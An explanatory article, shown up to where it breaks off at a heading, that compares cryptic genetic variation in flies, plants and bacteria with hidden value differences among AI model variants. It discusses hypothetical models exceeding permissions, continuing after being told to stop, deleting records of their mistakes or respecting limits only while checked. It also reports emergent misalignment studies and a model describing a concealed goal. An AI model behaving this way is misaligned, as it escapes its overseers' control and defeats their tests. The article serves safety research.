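# Cryptic variation in AI values: whether look-alike models hide differences that new deployments reveal

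## Cryptic variation in organisms and in AI models

Cryptic genetic variation consists of genetic differences within a population that have little or no effect on visible traits under usual conditions but a visible, heritable effect under conditions the population has rarely met. For instance, female yellow dung flies almost always have three sperm stores. When researchers raised the flies at a higher temperature, some females grew four, partly because of genetic differences already present in the population.

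AI models may have similar hidden variation. A developer trains many versions of a model, tests them on familiar tasks and releases the ones that behave well. Versions that look alike in testing may still differ in ways that matter only when someone gives them new tools, longer tasks or less supervision. The full hypothesis is that such differences in values build up unseen and that a new kind of use exposes many of them at once. It has no single author, and its parts come from evolutionary genetics, research on how trained models behave outside their tests, and AI safety.

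### What makes variation cryptic

The effect of a gene version, or allele, often depends on the organism's environment (gene-by-environment interaction) and can also depend on the rest of its genome (gene-by-gene interaction). Cryptic variation is a subclass of these two phenomena and needs no special mechanism. It differs from other cases in that the conditions that give the allele its effect were rare or absent in the population's past.

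Natural selection acts only on differences that change survival or reproduction, so an allele that is harmful only under rare conditions escapes removal the rest of the time and can become more common by chance. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, call this conditional neutrality. They report that in nematode worms, 59% of 308 genetic differences that altered the activity of distant genes had effects specific to one temperature, compared with 8% of 188 that altered a nearby gene. So dependence on conditions is common, at least for gene activity. Cryptic variation in the strict sense is a narrower category, because it appears only under rare conditions, and a temperature that the worms meet every summer would not count as rare.

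Geneticists use "cryptic variation" for two things that are easily confused. One is a particular DNA difference that has no visible effect until something unusual happens. The other is a rise in a population's heritable variance when it enters unusual conditions. Researchers can measure this rise without knowing which genes cause it. Similarly, they can measure how much behaviour varies across a group of AI models without finding what inside the models causes the variation.

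Many traits barely vary although the genes and surroundings behind them do. In 1942 the biologist C. H. Waddington named this evolved resistance to disturbance canalization. The usual explanation starts from stabilizing selection, which favours an intermediate form over departures on either side. According to *Capturing indirect genetic effects on phenotypic variability*, such selection favours any mechanism that reduces variation around the best form, whether the disturbance is genetic or environmental. Buyers can exert the same pressure. Slaughterhouses, for example, pay less for pigs from herds that vary too much in size and weight.

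A capacitor is a gene or mechanism that conceals the effects of other genetic differences until something disturbs it. Masel (2013), in *Q&A: Evolutionary capacitance*, compares it to an on/off switch and gives an example from yeast. A yeast cell builds a protein by reading along a stretch of genetic code until it reaches a stop signal, where a protein called Sup35 helps to end the process. Sup35 sometimes clumps together, leaving too little to do the job, so the cell occasionally reads past the stop signal and adds extra material to the end of the protein. Mutations could collect in the code beyond the signal because its exact content had made no difference. Once Sup35 clumps, many of them take effect at once. HSP90, a protein that helps other proteins to fold, is a better-known capacitor because of classic fruit-fly experiments. *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size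 reduction via atonal* describes it as running short under stress because damaged proteins need so much of it.

Variation can stay hidden without any of this machinery, though. Alleles can be silent because the conditions in which they have a visible effect have not come up, so finding hidden variation does not show that anything evolved to hide it. Hidden variation may also be detectable with the right instruments. *Cryptic variation fuels plant phenotypic change through hierarchical epistasis* points out that cryptic alleles can change how a protein works or how active a gene is while the organism looks the same.

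### From genes to weights

The behaviour of a modern AI model depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the biological analogy, weights correspond to genes, behaviour to the visible trait, and deployment (the tasks, tools and autonomy that people give a model) to the environment. The population is a set of variants, which are related models that differ in random seed (the arbitrary starting point of training), training run, checkpoint (a saved stage of one run) or fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Testing before release corresponds to selection, and the population's history to the range of situations that the models encountered in training and testing. A difference between variants is cryptic if it shows only in situations that were rare in that history.

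The analogy needs variation that passes from one model to the next. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built small language models that reproduce by writing out a string of text. The string is both the program that trains the child model and the text the child learns to recite, so a parent's copying error becomes a mutation in the child. In one lineage, the word "ever" turned into "evs." inside a comment, which the computer copies but never runs. All 20 offspring of the mutant carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of them. The mutation was heritable and had no visible effect, but it was neutral rather than cryptic because no condition in the experiment could have made a comment matter.

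Ordinary deployment copies a model's weights exactly, and, as Hintze notes, a lineage of exact copies does not evolve. A million running copies of one model therefore count as a single variant. Chance differences between the model's answers do not create new variants, because they leave the weights unchanged. They enter the lineage only if a later model trains on those answers.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) draws the analogy differently, treating a single item of knowledge as the counterpart of an allele and the sample of text on which a child model trains as the population. Training on a parent model's output then resembles genetic drift, the chance loss of rare alleles from a small population, and the worry is about the knowledge a lineage loses. For hidden differences in values, the whole model is the more useful unit, because the worry is that two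 models that pass the same tests are not interchangeable.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) reconstructed family trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. They treated each model's descriptive data, such as its licence, language and task, as its DNA, while conceding that the match is imperfect. Related models resembled one another, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child, which simple asexual reproduction would not produce. Laufer and colleagues attribute this to fast, directional change, in which many developers alter the same things in the same way. Biological mutation has no such shared direction. If values changed like this too, a large family of models could contain much less hidden variety than its size suggests. However, the study compared models'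 labels, and two models with the same licence may behave very differently.

Selection is the least secure part of the mapping. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) pairs the evaluation and retention of candidate models with differential reproductive success, meaning that some organisms leave more offspring than others. It includes a mathematical model in which the evaluator has the wrong target. An agent generates several altered versions of itself, keeps the one closest to that target, and repeats. It converges on the wrong behaviour as fast as it would have converged on the right one, and trying more versions speeds this up. Natural selection in the same model acts on real reproductive outcomes and eventually corrects the population, though very slowly if the error is small. Release testing has no such correction built in. It acts on scores, so a difference that never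 affects a score passes through, much as a silent allele passes through natural selection.

That last result also matters for hidden variety, because lineages that follow the same faulty evaluator develop the same faults. A testing regime can leave unmeasured differences intact while giving every variant the same fault in the traits it measures. The comparison between organisms and AI models doesn't show which effect is larger.

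### What "value" means

A value here is a consideration, such as honesty or keeping within the limits a user has set, that a model consistently favours in its conduct across some range of situations. The word implies nothing about feelings or inner experience.

Researchers who study values in AI models mostly work with something close to this. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines values as normative considerations that a model's responses state or demonstrate, and identifies 3,307 of them in hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. A few, such as transparency, appeared across contexts, but many were specific to particular kinds of conversation. The annotation instructions in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) focus on the model's own choices, especially where it has discretion. *Predicting Alignment Generalization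 with Value Representations* (2026) gives each value a short definition of what it pushes for, with no balancing clauses, and sets up situations in which one reply would serve one value and violate another. In each case, the evidence for a value is something the model wrote or did.

Some philosophers hold that having a desire is nothing more than being disposed to act in the right ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out this position, called dispositionalism, and the test that follows from it, which is whether a system's total set of behavioural dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Even for those who reject dispositionalism, the total set is hard to observe, because a disposition can exist before anything triggers it. A sugar cube is soluble before anyone drops it in water, and a model may likewise be disposed to exceed its permissions before anyone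 gives it permissions worth exceeding. A hidden tendency, or latent value, is a stable disposition to act on some value that the usual tests do not show.

Observers have to infer such a tendency from behaviour. Even someone who claims to read values directly from a model's weights must check that reading against how models with those weights behave. If one model misbehaves in one new setting, the setting may have brought out an existing tendency, or it may have created the behaviour where there was no tendency. The misconduct fits both explanations equally well. Comparing several variants provides more evidence.

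### Five variants and two outcomes

Suppose a developer trains five variants of one model from different random seeds. On 300 familiar tasks, each takes unauthorized actions less than 1% of the time. The developer then gives all five a harder job with more tools and less supervision, and measures the rate again. Two hypothetical outcomes show why the second measurement matters.

| Variant | Familiar tasks | New job, first outcome | New job, second outcome |
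|---|---|---|---|
| A | under 1% | 30% | 0% |
| B | under 1% | 30% | 5% |
| C | under 1% | 30% | 20% |
| D | under 1% | 30% | 45% |
| E | under 1% | 30% | 80% |
| Mean | under 1% | 30% | 30% |
| Standard deviation | under 1 point | 0 | about 29 points |

The average rises by the same amount in both columns, so a developer who reported only averages could not tell them apart. Each variant's rate can be written as the mean for that condition plus the variant's own departure from the mean. In the first outcome, only the mean changes. This mean shift points to the new conditions or to something all five variants share. (Real figures would not match so closely. With 100 new tasks per variant, chance alone would typically move each figure by four or five percentage points.) In the second outcome, the departures also grow, from almost nothing to −30, −25, −10, +15 and +50 points.

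Geneticists say that cryptic variation is "released" when a change of conditions makes a population more varied because of differences that already existed. This is unrelated to a company releasing a product. Only the second outcome could be release in this sense, and even then the differences might be new if the developer fine-tuned each variant separately for the new job. Geneticists have faced the same doubt, because some disturbances that expose old mutations also cause new ones. A difference in skill can also look like a difference in values. For example, variant A may have a clean record because it lacked the skill to use the tools.

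The old test may also be too small to reveal differences between variants. If a variant takes no unauthorized action in 300 tasks, its true rate is probably below 1%, but the test can't show how far below. A test of that size might not distinguish a variant that misbehaves once in 200 tasks from one that misbehaves once in 100,000. Machine-learning researchers call the more general case underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many models that score equally on the usual tests but differ elsewhere.

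The two outcomes call for different precautions. After a pure mean shift, testing any one variant under the new conditions is a fair guide to the other four. In the second case, testing variant A would be badly misleading about variant E.

### An early doubt about the analogy

*Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (Ng and Kinjo, 2022) reviews simulations of gene networks, in which genes turn one another up and down. At each step of development, a gene's activity depends on a weighted sum of the activity of the others. This makes the network mathematically equivalent to a recurrent neural network, a type that feeds its own results back in as input. Ng and Kinjo draw several parallels with machine learning. For example, an organism's useful response to a new environment resembles a trained network's good prediction on unfamiliar input, and later genetic adjustment resembles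 retraining. But they report a "lack of analogy" in machine learning for cryptic genetic variation. They argue that "neutral" weights, which add nothing to performance, tend to disappear because developers want simpler models and steadier predictions.

The objection is a short passage in a review, with no experiment to support it, and it applies only to idle weights. A cryptic allele need not be idle. One version of the nematode gene *nath-10* probably spread because it increased egg laying, and it also has hidden effects on vulva development. A weight could likewise improve performance on tested tasks and affect behavior on untested ones. And simplifying a model doesn't make it the same as its siblings.

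The simulations suggest that networks of this form can store hidden variation. Ng and Kinjo cite work by Espinosa-Soto and colleagues, in which populations that resisted mutation well carried more genetic variety and took on a wider range of forms after a large disturbance. In 2023, *Plasticity-led evolution as an intrinsic property of developmental gene regulatory networks* compared how far genetic variance rose in new environments across several versions of such a network, and the most complete version showed the largest rise. But these networks changed through random mutation and selection, whereas training adjusts an AI model's weights to reduce error, which might leave more hidden variation or less.

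There are three competing views of what happens when related AI models meet new conditions. On the stored-difference view, models that look alike accumulate different hidden tendencies, which a new deployment brings out. On the common-fault view, related models share the same hidden tendencies, so a new deployment changes their behaviour in the same way. On the context view, the new conditions themselves produce the behaviour, which reveals no stored value.

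## The view that hidden differences build up and then appear together

The stored-difference view builds on the fact that natural selection does not remove silent mutations, so they accumulate as new ones arise. If conditions then change so that many of them have an effect, the differences appear together, and a population that looked uniform for hundreds of generations can look varied within a single generation.

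Mutations that could supply hidden variation are plentiful. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review experiments that measured the effects of hundreds of thousands of gene variants in parallel. Most single mutations were neutral or slightly harmful, and the pattern of effects depended strongly on the environment. The amount of hidden variation in a population depends on its size, its mutation rate and the share of mutations whose effects vary with conditions. Three claims need more support: that the differences exist before conditions change, that they build up under ordinary selection, and that one change exposes many of them. No single experiment establishes all three.

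### Heat-shocked flies

The classic evidence comes from Waddington's *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (1953). He worked with a strain of fruit flies from Edinburgh whose wings always formed normally at 25 °C. When he heated the pupae to 40 °C for four hours, 747 of the 2,213 adults had a gap in the posterior crossvein, a small wing vein, or lacked it altogether.

About a third of the flies had responded to the heat, and the difference between them and the rest could have been luck. To find out whether it was heritable, Waddington bred two lines from the same stock and heated the pupae of both in every generation. He continued one line only from flies with abnormal veins and the other only from flies whose veins stayed normal. From the fifth generation he heated all the pupae at their most sensitive age, 21 to 23 hours after the pupal case formed. The table gives the share of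 heated flies with abnormal veins.

| Generation | Line bred from abnormal flies | Line bred from normal flies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

The two lines had the same ancestors and received the same heat, so the gap between them must come from inherited differences. In the line bred from normal flies, the rate fell, climbed back to 27% by generation 21, then dropped again, and Waddington could not explain why.

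In each generation Waddington also left some pupae from the abnormal line unheated. None of these developed abnormal veins until generation 14, when a few did, and by generation 16 the share was 1–2%. By breeding from these abnormal flies, he established four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies had abnormal veins at 25 °C without heat shock. He called this process, in which selection turns a trait that at first needs an unusual stimulus into one that develops without it, genetic assimilation.

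*Evolution of genetic assimilation* explains the process with a threshold. Flies produce different amounts of some factor, and a fly's veins are abnormal only if its amount exceeds the threshold. Heat lowers the threshold, so some flies exceed it. Selection raises the average amount until a few flies exceed the threshold even without heat.

Suppose, for illustration, that the amounts follow a bell curve, with the threshold 3.6 standard deviations above the average in normal conditions and 0.4 above it after heating. About 34% of heated flies would then have abnormal veins, but only about one unheated fly in 6,000. If selection raised the average by 1.5 standard deviations, about 86% of heated flies and 1.8% of unheated flies would have abnormal veins, close to Waddington's results in generation 16. These values were fitted to his results, so the match does not test the explanation. Two populations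 can therefore both look normal while one is much closer to the threshold than the other.

Waddington thought it unlikely that the heat had instead caused new mutations. The trait depended on many genes, so the heat would have had to cause many separate mutations, each in a fair number of flies at once, for them to become common in such large populations within so few generations. He acknowledged that his experiments could not settle where the gene differences came from.

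The heat also produced flies with other abnormalities, and Waddington expected selection would have worked about as well on those. This suggests that one disturbance can expose hidden differences in several traits, but he tested only one trait.

### One protein, many traits

In 1998, the biologists Rutherford and Lindquist found a much wider effect. They crossed standard laboratory flies with flies that carried a mutation in the gene for the capacitor HSP90. *These ‘master’ proteins protect us from deadly mutations* (Ball, 2026) reports that about 1.7% of the offspring had developmental defects, including deformed abdomens, missing eyes and misshapen legs and wings. Impairing HSP90 with a drug also produced abnormalities. The type of defect depended on the flies' genetic background, and defects appeared in wild populations as well as laboratory strains. When Rutherford and Lindquist bred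 from affected flies, the defects became common and soon no longer depended on the HSP90 mutation, much as Waddington's abnormal veins had stopped depending on heat.

Research on HSP90 is the best biological evidence that many hidden differences can appear at once. HSP90 helps fold proteins that many developmental processes need, so a shortage of it can affect almost any part of the body.

In thale cress, a small plant that geneticists often study, the same disturbance can bring out different faults in different varieties. Several varieties look alike when untreated. After a dose of geldanamycin, a drug that inhibits HSP90, one variety was the most likely to grow asymmetrical leaves, another was more often dwarfed with dark, curled leaves, and a third more often had tightly curled stems. A breeder could not have predicted which variety would develop which fault by inspecting the untreated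 plants.

Hidden mutations can have effects even when HSP90 is not defective. Ball describes work by the geneticist Georgios Karras and colleagues on human cells with mutations in *FANCA*, a gene involved in DNA repair. HSP90 normally keeps some of the mutant proteins working. At fever temperatures of 39–40 °C, there was too little HSP90 to mask the mutations, and the cells became more vulnerable to chemicals that damage DNA.

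Such differences can build up only if they also do the organism little harm while hidden. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* (Carey, Gorman and Rutherford, 2006) reports on six closely related lines of flies bred for or against an eye deformity that HSP90 controls. The share of flies with the deformity differed by up to 120-fold between lines, but the lines did not differ measurably in viability, lifespan or competitive fitness. This is strong evidence against a large harm, although laboratory tests could miss a small one that would matter over many generations in the wild.

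HSP90 hides only some kinds of difference. Milton, Ulane and Rutherford (2006), in *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, compared genetically matched flies with and without a working version of the gene. They found that HSP90 buffered only traits that normally hardly vary and come in distinct steps, such as the number of certain bristles. Debat, Milton and colleagues (2006), in *Hsp90 and the Quantitative Variation of Wing Shape in Drosophila melanogaster*, found no evidence that it hides genetic differences in wing shape. Both results fit the threshold explanation. A bristle is either there or not, so flies can differ a lot in their tendency to grow an extra one before any of them does. Wing shape varies by degrees, so small genetic differences in it are already visible.

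### Old mutations or new ones?

A serious objection to the HSP90 experiments is that the protein's loss can cause new mutations. Transposons are stretches of DNA that can move around the genome and may disable a gene by landing in it. Flies silence transposons with small RNA molecules called piRNAs, which HSP90 helps produce. If a shortage of HSP90 allowed transposons to move, the deformities might come from new mutations rather than stored differences.

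*The "Special" crystal-Stellate System in Drosophila melanogaster* describes a fly with an HSP90 mutation and an abnormal body. Researchers traced the defect to a transposon inserted in a gene called *noc*. *Silencing of Transposable Elements by piRNAs in Drosophila*, a review, treats new insertions as a likelier cause of such abnormalities in general than hidden genetic differences.

The main reply, made in *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, is that halving HSP90 activity, as Rutherford and Lindquist did, is enough to reveal hidden variation, but getting transposons to move seems to take a much larger loss. Part of the evidence comes from flies with one faulty copy of *piwi*, a gene that works with HSP90 in the silencing system. In a genetic background chosen for its sensitivity, mothers with the faulty copy had many more offspring with eye outgrowths, although their transposons were no more active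 than usual. The crystal-Stellate work also fits the dose argument, because the males that showed signs of failed silencing had two faulty copies of the HSP90 gene.

Yeast provides more direct evidence. Researchers exposed genetic differences by inhibiting HSP90 with a drug, then confirmed that some of these differences had existed beforehand. This shows that stored variation is real, but not that it caused every abnormality in every experiment. Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, reports that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure with modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the effect. *Transposons, environmental changes, and heritable induced phenotypic variability* calls the two explanations "perhaps complementary rather than alternative", which seems right, since mild disturbances probably reveal mostly old differences, while severe ones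 add new damage.

AI researchers can avoid this problem more easily than biologists can. If they give several variants new tools or instructions without changing the weights, any differences between the variants' weights must have been there already.

### Building up under ordinary selection

Waddington started with populations that already contained hidden variation, as did Rutherford and Lindquist, so their experiments do not show it accumulating, but two experiments with simpler systems do.

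Hayden and colleagues (2011) let mutations accumulate in populations of RNA enzymes, which are RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions, while selecting for good performance on a familiar target. They then switched to an unfamiliar target. Some molecules that performed as well as the original on the old target were better suited to the new one. Harrisson, Pavlova and colleagues (2014) report in *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations* that populations with large amounts of hidden variation adapted six times faster than populations with little.

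The biologists Zheng, Payne and Wagner did something similar with bacteria that carried the gene for a yellow fluorescent protein, according to *Hidden genetic variations power evolutionary leaps* (2019), an account from the Santa Fe Institute. They first introduced extra mutations into the gene and discarded any bacteria whose colour fell outside a narrow range of yellow. The colour stayed the same while the gene's sequence became more varied. They then selected for green, both in these populations and in controls that lacked the extra variation. The populations with stored variation evolved greener and more genetically diverse proteins than the controls, and they reached green by several different routes.

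The yellow stage is the closest biological parallel to testing AI models before release, because the team checked one visible property, kept whatever passed and ignored everything else. But the team deliberately raised the mutation rate, so the result does not show how fast such variation would build up naturally. The experiment also measured how well the bacteria evolved under further selection after the switch, whereas the main concern for AI models is how differently they behave at the moment of the switch, before anyone selects among them again.

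Extra variation does not always help adaptation. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which bacteria carried one or two copies of a fluorescent protein gene and evolved under selection for a different colour. Populations with two copies accumulated more mutations and tolerated more genetic diversity, but they did not consistently reach the target colour faster, and one of the copies often stopped working.

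Hidden differences can also affect how a molecule responds to later mutations. In one experiment, researchers mutated two versions of an enzyme that did the same job but differed in eight amino acids, because one had evolved to withstand heat. The heat-resistant version kept its shape better when mutated, so it could gain activities that the other could not. Similarly, two AI models that behave alike might respond differently to the same fine-tuning.

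The stored differences are likely to be more harmful if the conditions that reveal them have been rare. Selection can remove the worst mutations only when those conditions occur, and the mutations that remain after occasional exposure would be milder and might even be useful. On this reasoning, even occasional tests under unusual conditions could make a family of AI models safer, as long as developers rejected the models that failed.

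Hidden variation is common, and experimenters can expose it, but how often it has shaped evolution in the wild is uncertain. Biologists can trace few adaptations in the wild to variation that was previously hidden. In one possible case, oceanic sticklebacks raised in less salty water showed much more heritable variation in body size, which may have helped their freshwater relatives evolve smaller bodies.

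### The argument for AI models

The stored-difference view of AI can be set out as seven premises. Most are empirical, and later sections cover the evidence for them.

| | Premise | Kind of claim | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release tests cover a limited set of behaviours in a limited range of situations. | Empirical, and hardly in dispute | Do models that look alike differ underneath? |
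| 2 | Choosing models by their test scores cannot remove a difference that never affects a score. | Logical | None needed |
| 3 | Many models with different tendencies pass the same tests, and chance helps to decide which of them a training run produces. | Empirical | Do models that look alike differ underneath? |
| 4 | Safety training leaves some of these differences in place. | Empirical | Does safety training remove hidden tendencies or cover them? |
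| 5 | Later models inherit the differences, and new ones add to them. | Empirical | Do hidden differences grow over successive models? |
| 6 | New tasks, tools or levels of autonomy give many of the differences an effect at once. | Empirical | Do new tasks, tools and autonomy widen the differences, and suddenly? |
| 7 | The behaviour that then appears comes from tendencies the models already had. | Partly empirical, and partly a question of what counts as a tendency | The view that new conditions create the behaviour |

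If all seven are true, variants that looked alike in testing will behave very differently after a large enough deployment shift, and the gap in behavior will tend to be wider the longer the differences have built up.

Values may escape testing more easily than skills because, some alignment researchers argue, feedback from the environment corrects errors of skill. An AI agent that misremembers a command gets an error message and can try again. An agent that is slightly too willing to exceed its permissions gets no such message, since the command works and the task may even finish sooner. Unless someone has written a test for that particular overreach, nothing pushes the agent back towards what its developers wanted. The argument is plausible, but it shows only that errors in values can persist, and different variants might all have the same error.

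The most distinctive claim is that many differences appear at once. In flies, this happens because a single protein, HSP90, supports many processes. Something similar can happen in AI models without an equivalent of HSP90, because one change in deployment can make many kinds of conduct possible. Suppose that three variants of a chat assistant have no access to files or other programs. One is disposed to keep working after a user tells it to stop, one to give itself extra permissions, and one to delete the record of its mistakes, but none of them can do so as a chat assistant. If a developer gives all three control of a computer, all three differences could appear in the same week. The results for bristles and wing shape suggest that differences in all-or-nothing behavior would be the best hidden. A model either deletes a record or does not, so a tendency to do so could remain invisible for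 a long time, while a difference in politeness, which is a matter of degree, would probably show in ordinary conversation.

The weakest premise is that differences build up over successive models. Developers change weights less randomly than mutation changes genes, and they often retrain or replace a model altogether, which might erase old differences as easily as it adds new ones. Without accumulation, the view still holds in a weaker form. A change in deployment could still reveal differences between variants that had passed the same tests, but later generations of models would have no more hidden variation than the first.

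The other two views each conflict with a different premise of this one. On the context view, the behaviour was not stored. On the common-fault view, tests do miss a great deal and safety training may leave hidden tendencies in place, but chance has little effect on what those tendencies are, because related models learn from much the same data in much the same way.

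## The view that related models share the same hidden values

The common-fault view holds that models' hidden tendencies come mainly from what the models share in training. Training a large model from scratch is so expensive that most deployed systems descend from a few runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Those runs use overlapping text, much of it from the public web. Developers then apply similar post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. If this view is right, changing the random seed should have little effect on hidden tendencies, contrary to the third premise of the argument for stored differences.

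### Shared parts and shared failures

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one pathogen can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even without a sudden shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire must take the second name on the list. With an independent ranking, it would often get its own first choice, and under mild conditions that choice is better on average than the second name on the shared list. So for any level of human accuracy,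 there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall if neither used it. The proof covers ordinary conditions, not sudden changes, but it shows that independence has a value that accuracy scores do not measure.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system failed by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, we would expect both to fail the same 1%. If the share whom both fail is actually 4%, the ratio is 4.

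In one set of experiments, they trained small models on credit and census records to predict outcomes such as whether a person had health insurance. In some groups all the models learned from the same people's records, while in others each model learned from different people's records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio, with some exceptions, but error rates stayed almost identical, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

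Sharing a parent model had less consistent effects. When Bommasani and colleagues adapted the language model RoBERTa to several tasks, failures overlapped most among the versions that kept all of its weights and trained only a new output layer. But a method that kept 99.92% of the weights produced no more overlap than one that changed them all. Among image models, failures overlapped most among those with no shared parent. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these models had all learned the quirks of one narrow collection of celebrity photographs, while the others had a parent trained on much broader data. If so, sharing a parent matters less than what the models were trained on.

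Large language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more on errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for shared developers. Some of this agreement may reflect the questions rather than the models, because a wrong answer can be tempting to anyone.

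Models from different companies can also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Earlier research found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

All of these results concern mistakes in classification, knowledge or prediction. Exceeding permissions is a different kind of failure from answering a question wrongly, so overlapping errors do not show that models share values. The same literature also contains evidence against this view. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work on the "Rashomon effect", in which many equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same individual.

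### A shared cast of characters

Research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely, gives a more direct reason to expect shared values. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly. The advice datasets had little in common except that the answers were wrong, yet they all caused a similar degree of misalignment.

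To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They strengthened these one at a time and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

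This analysis covered only descendants of GPT-4o, so it shows a shared tendency within one family. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models, where fine-tuning strengthened features linked to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features responsible and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that such a pattern can be located before anyone has trained a misaligned model, which suggests that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model.

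*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, offers a general account of these findings. In this account, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formal version, each training example is evidence that raises the weight of characters who would have given that reply and lowers the weight of those who would not.

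The strongest argument for the common-fault view uses the ordinary rule for updating on evidence. Suppose a model could have either of two characters, one that always respects limits and one that respects them only while someone is checking. The odds between them after post-training equal the odds before, multiplied by how likely the first was to give the training replies and divided by how likely the second was. If both would have given the same replies in every training conversation, the two likelihoods are equal and post-training leaves the odds where pretraining set them. Every variant with the same pretraining then has the same odds.

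Marks and colleagues describe a disposition that Claude Opus 4 probably learned from text. When they began the model's reasoning with words about concealing a secret goal, it went on to describe making paperclips. Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have encouraged that goal, but it is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Other models that learned from the same writing might well produce the same goal.

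They also argue that training would reuse characters instead of building new motives, because imitating characters is already a flexible way to pursue goals and most post-training consists of conversations that a helpful person could plausibly have. They compare this reuse to how evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones for many different animals.

But Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is, and one of their tests complicates it. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a person flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, then measured the probability it gave each result. In one version, it gave the preferred outcome an 88% chance and the other 1%. The bias appeared across 50 versions. Before post-training, the same model typically gave each outcome about 50%. So post-training either created this preference or caused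 an existing one to affect the model's predictions, and differences in post-training could then produce differences in values. Marks and colleagues think such effects may grow as developers do more post-training, though they did not find that their account became a worse guide in 2025, when post-training expanded greatly.

### Where two model families settle

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) provides evidence about what post-training selects. The study used two model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, whose developers published checkpoints from each stage of training. It tested random choices, not values, with 15 tasks such as picking a digit or rolling a die. It began the model's reply in 100 different ways, from playful to formal, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

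The base model (the model before post-training) gave answers that depended heavily on the opening. For example, the most likely digit might be 7 after one opening and 1 after another. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example replies, all 100 openings gave nearly the same distribution of answers. That distribution closely matched one that the base model had already produced for a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues call this base distribution the seed, and identified it as the one with the smallest average squared difference from the fine-tuned distributions.

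Later training stages changed the proportions, but the models mostly kept favouring the same options. Samanta and colleagues tracked how much probability each model gave to the options that made up the top 90% of the seed's probability. By the end of training, that share was about 1.43 times its base-model level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. The pattern did not hold for random whole numbers from 1 to 500, and the researchers could not find a seed for open-ended tasks such as naming a random colour.

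In the most relevant test, Samanta and colleagues searched one family's base model for the distribution closest to what the other family produced after fine-tuning. The other family's answers gathered around this distribution, the seed, during fine-tuning and concentrated further on its peaks in later stages. The researchers conclude that the seed depends on the task and the data rather than on the model.

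This is weaker than a forecast, because Samanta and colleagues used the second family's fine-tuned answers to choose the seed. The result shows that the first base model already contained a similar distribution, but whether anyone could have identified it beforehand remains an open question in the paper. They also describe the two training pipelines as completely independent, although the Allen Institute for AI developed both and used its Tulu 3 methods to post-train OLMo 2. A preference for the number 7 has no consequences, so there was little reason for training to discourage it. It is unknown whether a willingness to deceive or to exceed permissions settles in the same way.

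### Do preferences grow more alike with scale?

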